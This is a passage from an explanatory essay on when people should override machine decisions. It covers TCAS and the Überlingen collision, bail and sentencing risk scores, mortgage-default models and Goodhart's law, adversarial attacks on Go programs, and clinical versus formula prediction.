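The computer is part of TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without help from the ground. Each unit queries nearby aircraft by radio, and their transponders automatically reply with their altitude. The unit calculates the distance from the delay before a reply and the closing speed from a series of replies, then divides distance by closing speed to get the time left. At cruising height, it announces "traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. Two airliners crossing at right angles at 465 knots close at about 660 knots, so they are still 6.4 nautical miles apart when the advisory is issued.

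The unit estimates how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each put between the aircraft, and chooses the better one. It sends its choice by data link to the other aircraft's unit, which must then choose the opposite. If both units choose the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher transponder address (a number unique to each aircraft) reverses its choice.

Whether an order is safe depends on what the other crew does. Suppose TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both obey, the aircraft separate quickly. If one crew does nothing, the other's manoeuvre still opens a gap. But if the first crew descends because a controller told them to, both aircraft descend, and the second crew's obedience brings them closer. In 2002 the controller could not foresee this, because radar screens did not show TCAS orders and he learned of one only if a pilot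 reported it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Russian Tupolev carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders.

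| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but both crews begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
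| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's two pilots, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

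Either order alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev lost 1,110 feet in those 36 seconds, so if only one aircraft had descended, it would have passed that far below the other.

The investigators listed the crew's continued descent against the TCAS order and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time as immediate causes. They also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguous wording from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently.

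In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft had already nearly collided in the same way, when one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

Since ICAO rewrote its procedures in 2003, pilots have had to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, says that crews trained in the United States had always put TCAS first. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

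Engineers also made the system less dependent on pilots following its instructions. A later version of the software, which European rules required on airliners from December 2015, checks whether two aircraft are moving in the same direction despite their instructions, and if so can reverse one of the instructions. Airbus has developed an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre.

### When an override is worth having

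A judge who overrides a risk score does not endanger the next defendant's hearing, so the argument for requiring pilots to obey a machine does not apply in court. The case for letting judges override scores depends on whether their overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce.

For yes-or-no verdicts this takes one line of arithmetic. If a machine is right in a share A of cases, a person overrides it in a share s, and a share q of those overrides are corrections, then:

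Accuracy with overrides = A + s × (2q − 1)

Overriding a machine improves accuracy only if the overrides correct more verdicts than they spoil. If a machine is right 75% of the time and a person overrides one case in five, accuracy rises to 79% when 60% of the overrides are corrections and falls to 71% when 40% are. This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which a court might not.

A person can be fairly good at a task and still be wrong most of the time when they disagree with a machine. Suppose the person is right 65% of the time, the machine is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person always follows their own view, they will disagree with the machine in 42.5% of cases and be right in only 38% of those. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* uses the same two accuracy figures to explain why people stick to their own judgment anyway.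 When they look at a single case, they can't tell whether it is one where they are right and the machine is wrong.

People sometimes accept a machine's wrong verdict because it came from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. They also sometimes reject a machine's right verdict, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

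People sometimes reject a machine's verdict for reasons other than aversion. The Tupolev crew rejected a correct order from the machine because a controller had told them to do the opposite.

### What New York's judges missed

Bail decisions are better suited than sentencing to a study of overrides, because the judge only has to predict what a defendant will do before trial. The difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, is that nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

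*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined about 750,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model on information the judges also had, such as the charge and the defendant's record. They could not observe whether jailed defendants would have returned, so they used differences in how often judges released defendants to account for the missing outcomes.

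Cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 people and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved. They treat the ten the model rates riskiest as jailed, count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, and compare that count with the one for the 80 people strict judges released. They don't have to guess how people whom every judge would have jailed would have behaved.

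In the team's simulations, a model that jailed as many people as the judges did would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Both figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. The working-paper version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), reports similar results in national data and suggests that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

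Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later, more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it does not contradict the earlier simulation, but it is also compatible with many judges doing reasonably well.

The simulation replaced the judge with the model, so none of this shows what happens when a judge has a score and can ignore it.

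### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases there, found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in the number of people released. The share released without posting money rose by 13 percentage points at first, according to The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges returned to their earlier habits.

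The judges may have had a reason other than stubbornness for going back to their old ways. Missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose after the law took effect, as one would expect when courts release more people. Stevenson's results show that a mandatory score doesn't always have a lasting effect on decisions, but they don't show whether the judges were wrong to go back.

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing raises doubts about what counts as an error. In the early 2000s, its courts began using the scores to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. A separate score allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final decision. To measure the scores' influence, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below a cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly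 identical apart from the recommendation.

Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion.

The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for a risk score with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges gave lighter sentences to low-scoring people and harsher ones to high-scoring people. This should have reduced crime if the scores had improved the judges' forecasts, but the researchers found no robust fall in reoffending.

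Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so their scores are high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had fully complied. The judges' overrides look like mistakes when measured against reoffending but may be correct given what a young offender deserves. The researchers conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how badly judges predict.

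This defence of discretion does not address its effect on racial disparities. In the courts that responded most to the scores, black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants', partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The journal version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

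### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closest to measuring overrides alone. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention, and the judge could override the recommendation for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

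A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, which doesn't show how skilled she is. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest. If her group had more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests), her overrides had made the selection worse.

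Some of the people the algorithm would have released went to jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. Judges in this court get cases more or less by chance. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to the point where a judge releases everyone. They repeated this for each score cutoff.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though that figure has a large standard error of 14 points. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. These results also held for violent offences alone and for offences weighted by their cost to society.

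Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate for all defendants, if released, is 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct, and so that judges jailed safer people than they released. That conclusion looks too strong, because the jailed group is small and a one-point error in the 14.7% estimate would change the 9% by about six points. The study's main finding is more reliable because it changes little across several estimation methods.

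The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and at similar scores. Experience, party and law degrees did not distinguish the two groups, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the score left out, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

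### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score that rates the risk of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. In the first results, from about 1,900 cases, seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that the judge became more lenient with women, and stricter with men rated risky.

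Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others later used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Giving the judge the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate, which seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study.

The two studies define accuracy differently. Angelova and her co-authors hold the release rate fixed, so an overly strict cutoff doesn't count against an algorithm. The Wisconsin analysis uses the score's own cutoffs, so a score that ranks defendants well can still do badly if it recommends bail too often. The Wisconsin trial is small and covers only one county, but it doesn't require extrapolating to judges who release everyone. The fairest reading is that most bail judges add little to a good ranking of defendants, but that a court should not adopt a tool's recommendations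 just because its ranking is good.

### Time, information and independence

An unlimited right to overrule a machine is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. In the mid-Atlantic court, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS order and the collision, and the controller's repeated instruction interrupted their discussion of the order.

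Freddie Mac's second human review suggested that people rarely improve on a machine by looking again at the same facts. The mid-Atlantic report did contain extra facts, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's warning of mental illness. These helped the judges who could pick out what mattered, but gave the others more to misread.

Independence is harder to secure. As in the *Loomis* case, a judge who has read the score may not know what she would have decided without it. She also has her own position to protect. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have. A low score helps a judge defend a lenient decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* tested this effect using a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some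 cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with the recommendation making some decisions less risky for the judge, apart from any information it provides about the defendant.

Judges can also cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions at pretrial hearings, a practice described in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which is based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In such a case the record shows the judge and the score in agreement, although the judge may have consulted the score only after deciding.

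### Where the last word helps

To overrule a machine well, a person must know something relevant that the machine does not. The astronaut John Glenn did in 1962, when the automatic system controlling his Mercury capsule's orientation began to malfunction and waste fuel. *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* describes how he switched to manual control, tried the automatic system once more for re-entry, and looked outside to correct its small remaining error. When the automatic system failed on Gordon Cooper's flight the following year, he lined up the capsule and fired the rockets by hand, and landed on target.

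Nobody else's safety depended on either man obeying the automatic system. In collision avoidance, other people's safety does depend on the pilot obeying, so the exception for pilots has to be narrow. A pilot who can see that a descent would hit a mountain is justified in refusing it, but one who only thinks the other aircraft will pass below is not, because the other crew is already acting on the opposite order.

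A court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides could try to identify the judges who make them. Skill seems to last, since the mid-Atlantic judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rate them reliably, and selective labels would also distort a court's own records.

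Another option is to limit how far a person may depart from the machine. In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people forecast students' class rankings, and some could shift an algorithm's forecast by at most 10, 5 or 2 percentage points. People given this option were more likely to use the algorithm than people who had to accept its forecast unchanged. Those who adjusted it did worse than the algorithm alone, but better than people who relied on their own judgment.

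Manual controls also caused problems for the Mercury astronauts. Alan Shepard forgot to turn off the manual system after reactivating the automatic one, which wasted fuel, though his flight was short enough not to need it. Scott Carpenter left both systems running for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and came down 250 miles past his target.

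## What happens to a score once decisions depend on it

Freddie Mac tested its worksheet on loans that lenders had made without it, and the New York bail study tested a model that no judge had used. Tests like these measure how well a formula sorts cases produced by the old way of deciding, and those cases can change once decisions depend on the formula. Lenders may stop checking facts that the formula doesn't count. The economy may enter a state that the old records don't cover. And when many lenders adopt one formula, their combined decisions can change the house prices that each of them took as given.

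### Lenders who stopped asking

In 1997 lenders sold investors about 30% of new subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. By 2006 they sold almost 85%. They pooled the loans into securities, an arrangement called securitization, and the buyers bore the losses when borrowers defaulted.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that selling loans to investors changed what lenders bothered to find out. A credit score and a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's price) are hard information, which a lender can pass on to an investor as a number. Soft information includes signs that the borrower's employer is about to lay people off, or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. It takes a loan officer's time to collect, and an investor cannot verify it, so investors set the price of a loan from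 its hard information and interest rate alone. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore gains nothing from asking more questions, and it loses a sale if the answers are bad.

Suppose 100 people with a score of 600 apply for a loan, and 20 of them are about to lose their jobs, which their credit files don't show. Ten of those 20 would default, and so would four of the other 80. A loan officer who asks about work turns down the 20, and four of the 80 loans go bad, a rate of 5%. A statistician who fits a formula to these records will conclude that people with a score of 600 default 5% of the time, but that rate is partly a result of the loan officer's screening. If the lender then stops asking about work, it lends to all of the same 100 applicants, and 14 default.

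Rajan and his colleagues could not observe soft information, so they looked for signs that it had disappeared. If lenders had stopped using it, interest rates should have followed the hard numbers more closely. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates, and in 2006 they explained almost 50%. (Scores might simply have become more informative as credit bureaus collected more data, but then predictions of default should not have got worse.)

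The predictions did get worse. The team fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later borrowers would default within two years. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The underestimate grew as lenders sold more of their loans, and it was largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, the people a loan officer would have learned most about by asking questions. From 2003 it was also clearly larger for borrowers who gave little proof of their income. When the team repeated the test within the earlier period, predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

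Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for the underpredicted defaults on loans made up to 2004, because prices were rising during those loans' first two years. For loans from the last two years, the team first tried refitting the model every year. They then also gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted default rate fell short of the actual one.

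| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted every year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model removed a little over 40% of the shortfall. The periodic revalidation that Regulation B requires would probably remove less, because the refitted model needed two years of payments to learn from loans made in 2005, and a lender deciding on an application in 2006 did not have those yet. House prices explained about half of the remaining shortfall. These figures come from a draft, but the article that Rajan, Seru and Vig published in 2015 reaches the same conclusion.

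### Goodhart's law and the cutoff of 620

A second group of researchers looked for careless lending around a FICO score of 620. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults came from borrowers with scores below 620, and 620 became an industry rule of thumb. A borrower with a score of 621 carries almost the same risk as one with 619, but lenders made many more loans just above the line than just below it.

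Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, interpreted the credit score cutoff of 620 as an investors' rule that made loans to borrowers just above it easier to sell. Among the loans that lenders sold, those just above the cutoff defaulted more often than those just below it, despite the borrowers' higher scores. The team concluded that lenders had checked borrowers above the cutoff less carefully because they could count on finding a buyer. They found the pattern only in loans where a lender's checking could have made a difference.

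Bubb and Kaufman (2011) think that lenders used the 620 rule to decide how closely to examine an applicant, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. In their main sample of conforming loans, those that meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. The two sides still disagreed after Keys and his co-authors replied that this sample mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the rule applied only to low-documentation loans.

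If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump in defaults at 620 is no evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. But both sides attribute the jump to a change in how carefully lenders checked borrowers, and lenders changed their checks because somebody had decided that 620 mattered. As a result, loans to borrowers just above 620 were riskier than loans to borrowers just below it.

Economists would recognise this as a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Rajan and his colleagues instead cite the American economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a model fitted under one policy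 will mislead under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody tampers with a score. Borrowers can try to raise their scores just before applying, so Rajan and colleagues checked for this. A temporarily raised score should drop soon after the loan is made, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model failed mostly on borrowers with low ones. Lenders made the scores less reliable simply by no longer doing the work that had made them look so reliable.

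A score deteriorates more when the process it replaced relied more on facts the score leaves out. The lending models held up better for borrowers who documented their income and assets, because loan officers had less left to discover about them.

### When the economy changes

Models that predict loan defaults also fail when nobody has reacted to them. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, fitted logistic regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees, to millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both kinds of model could be very inaccurate when tested on loans from other periods. The failures continued after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying pooled mortgages, so the loss of soft information through securitization cannot fully explain them.

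They argue that the facts on an application predict the later events that cause defaults, such as a lost job, better in some years than in others. Fitting the models to a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression steadier but made little difference to the random forest. For loans made shortly before the crash, the two explanations overlap, and neither study can show exactly how much each contributed. The errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 are harder to attribute to the economy.

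The pandemic allows a cleaner test because reliance on credit models did not cause it. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares car loans approved by software with car loans approved by people at the same lender. Lenders normally send easy applications to software and difficult ones to people, so a direct comparison would be unfair. But at two lenders, the chance that software made the decision jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan's finance company, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 at 700. Borrowers just above and below these scores are much alike, so a difference in their default rates should reflect whether software or a person made the decision.

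Khoei found no significant difference in default rates among loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, those that software approved were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within a year, 9.1 within two years and 14.3 within three.

The 14.3-point figure applies only to the few loans whose handling changed at a line, which is how it can be so much larger than the 2.7% three-year default rate among all loans near these lines. In Khoei's main estimates, crossing a line after the pandemic began raised the chance of automated approval by about 5.5 points. The 14.3 points therefore correspond to a difference in defaults across the line of roughly 0.8 points, which the method scales up about eighteen times. It would scale up any other small difference between the two sides by the same factor, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

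A second comparison supports the direction of the first. Over the same three horizons, default rates at lenders that relied entirely on software rose by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 points more than at lenders that also used human underwriters. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low scores and small deposits. Fully automated lenders may differ from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic, but Khoei found no sign that the mix of borrowers had shifted.

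Once the pandemic began, human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than the software did, and lent a lower share of the car's value. Khoei thinks they knew that payment holidays and government cheques had inflated many credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit. This is an inference, because the data record the loan terms but not the underwriters' reasons. The software could not have learned about the inflated scores or the expected layoffs from past repayments. Khoei also suggests that lenders were slow to change their models because they needed the CFPB's approval, but Regulation B leaves validation to the lender and sets up no approval process.

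The gap later narrowed, apparently because lenders refitted their models to repayments from the pandemic period. Refitting therefore works better against a change in the economy than against lenders who have stopped asking questions, though it can't be done until enough borrowers have defaulted. Until then, a lender can use human underwriters if it still has some. Fully automated lenders had none, and lenders with both human and automated underwriting moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people, because their underwriters were already busy and new ones take time to train.

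These results are compatible with the randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in which car loans underwritten by an algorithm defaulted less often than those underwritten by humans. That experiment took place in ordinary times. To choose between the two methods, a lender needs to know how much the algorithm gains in a normal year, how much it loses in an abnormal one, and how often abnormal years occur. A few years of loan records are little help in estimating how often they occur.

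### One formula for many lenders

A formula that is accurate for every borrower in a stable economy could still cause trouble when most of the market uses it. One lender that approves larger mortgages has no noticeable effect on house prices, but if many lenders do so at once, buyers can bid more for the same houses, and the higher prices then enter the formula through the loan-to-value ratio.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute a 10% rise in large loans relative to income to Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. Among early users, the share of loans above two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 22%. To measure the effect on house prices, they compared postal areas by the early users' share of the local market in 1993. An extra 4.4 percentage points of market share, one standard deviation, raised prices by about 1.8% over three years.

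Prices in the more exposed areas had not been rising faster before the lenders adopted the system. Similar lenders that had not adopted it showed no such effect on local prices, and neither did early users of Fannie Mae's system, which at first applied the old rules.

A common formula also links distant places, because a change in its rules reaches every lender that uses it at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured this for pairs of counties by comparing the link between them when the system's users count as separate lenders with the link when they count as one. Suppose one lender has 10% of the market in one county, a different lender has 10% in another, and the two have no other connection. As separate lenders, they create no link between the counties. If both adopt Loan Prospector, they count as one lender, and the link is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The estimates imply that a link this strong would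 raise the correlation between the two counties' yearly price changes by 27 percentage points.

Few pairs of counties were so closely linked, and an increase of one standard deviation raised the correlation by only about one point. The timing still supports the explanation. Sharing Fannie Mae's system had no effect on the correlation at first, but it had a positive effect once the data included the years after 1998, by which time that system had adopted similar statistical rules.

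Foote and colleagues agree that the new underwriting technology loosened income limits in the 1990s, but they do not attribute the housing boom of the 2000s to it. In the 1990s, mortgages grew faster relative to income for lower-income borrowers, as one would expect when lenders relax a limit on payments. During the boom, average mortgage sizes rose by similar proportions at every income level, which fits a widespread belief that prices would keep rising. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, Foote and colleagues also concluded that the technology had no material effect on house prices, partly because prices had not risen faster in lower-income areas and partly because they assumed that lenders adopted the technology as soon as it appeared.

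Johnson and Tzur-Ilan dispute both steps. Lenders used the two systems for less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997 and just over 60% in 2001, so any effect on national prices would have built up gradually. Their estimates also show borrowing rising at all income levels, so prices in poorer areas would not stand out.

Their evidence on local prices in the mid-1990s is stronger because it compares areas that differed in their exposure to the new rules and had followed similar trends until then. Their national estimate, that the spread of the two systems could account for a 16% rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005, is much weaker. It assumes that later users affected prices as early ones had and that local effects add up across the country. The second assumption may not hold, because if lenders everywhere lend more, interest rates may rise and cancel part of the effect. Foote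 and colleagues could therefore still be largely right about the boom, even if they are wrong about the 1990s.

Freddie Mac's own comparison would not have shown any of this, because a thousand loans are too few to affect house prices.

### Go programs that lose to weaker play

The best Go programs are, on average, stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to defeat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they do not play Go well in general. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

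Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including a version of the program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. That version reached superhuman strength, though it was weaker than the usual design at the same computing budget. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained opponent.

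A program can be this strong and this vulnerable because an average depends on which cases come up. If cases fall into several kinds, then:

Average accuracy = (share of cases of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

Suppose a program plays correctly in 99.9% of ordinary positions but always fails in one unusual kind, which arises once in 10,000 games. Its average is still about 99.9%. An opponent who can steer every game into that kind of position reduces the average to zero, although the program has not changed. Ordinary players would rarely have revealed the weakness.

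The lenders who stopped asking about jobs changed the accuracy term instead, because a given score now covered a different mix of borrowers. The pandemic probably changed both terms. When many lenders share a formula, their mistakes can also come at the same time, which the equation leaves out. If 5% of a lender's loans fail over ten years, it can usually absorb the losses when they are spread out, but it may not survive if most of them fall in one year, when every other lender with the same formula is also selling repossessed houses.

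An average is a good guide to cases like those that produced it, as long as nobody is choosing cases to exploit it. This problem doesn't affect KataGo's ratings of professional games, because the players were trying to beat each other. But KataGo's average record could mislead someone betting on it against a stranger who has had time to study it.

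## Why some handovers were accepted and others contested

Accuracy alone does not decide whether experts give way to machines. By 2001, six years after Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, American mortgage lenders used automated systems for over 60% of eligible loans. Clinical psychologists have had evidence in favour of formulas since the 1950s, from far more studies than the lenders had, yet half a century later most of them still relied on their own judgment. Acceptance here means only that people let the machine's decision stand, whether or not they have good reason to.

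### Formulas that psychologists ignored

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. A clinician can weigh the facts in her head, or anyone can put them through a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well in every one, if a study that Meehl first scored for the clinicians is counted as a tie.

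Some of these formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were ones that experts thought favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, which were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had the same two figures, plus several other test results, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student, but they only matched the equation for women and did worse for men.

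Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the later research on health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Of their 136 studies, 64 clearly favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 were close to a tie. A clear advantage meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or profession in common, and experienced clinicians did no better against the formula than novices.

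The formula's 64 wins are 47% of the studies, the top of the range that Grove and colleagues report. Other ways of analysing the data lower the share to as little as 33%. Grove and Meehl also credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less. That is fair for a hospital that already records the facts the formula needs, but less so for a clinician who would have to find a formula tested on patients like hers. However, the comparison favoured the clinicians in most of the studies, because they had all the information the formula used and more.

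*Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) seems to be the first study to measure how often psychologists used formulas. The researchers wrote to 491 clinical psychologists and 183 replied. Of those, 98% used their own judgment to make predictions and 31% used formulas. The most common reason for not using formulas was that the approach was "conceptually misguided". Without an earlier survey, it is unclear how much practice had changed since 1954, and the respondents may not be typical, but 31% is a small share after 55 years of favourable studies.

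Grove and Meehl mainly blame poor scientific training, but also cite fear for jobs, professional pride, attachment to theories and a general dislike of being beaten by computers. The survey partly supports the training explanation, because how much respondents had heard about formulas in graduate school accounted for most of the other patterns in its answers. But no factor reliably predicted use when the researchers cross-validated their results. A simpler explanation is that clinicians lost nothing by ignoring a formula. They seldom learned how their forecasts turned out, and no one above them insisted on the formula. A lender that ignored a good forecast of default, by contrast, lost money.

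### Losing faith after a mistake

Experiments on individuals suggest that people also resist handovers because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical forecast and a human one. Participants often chose the human forecast, and were more likely to do so after watching the algorithm perform, even when they saw it outperform the human.

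Grove and Meehl had already argued against forgiving people more readily on the grounds that people learn from their mistakes and formulas cannot. In a 1965 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, judges found out immediately whether each of 861 judgments was right, but they were still not close to as accurate as an equation that gave four variables equal weight. A statistician can also correct a formula after an error, and the corrected formula will treat every later case the same way.

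Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported an apparently contrary result in 2019, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, links this preference to analytical and predictive tasks, where people expect machines to be more objective or consistent.

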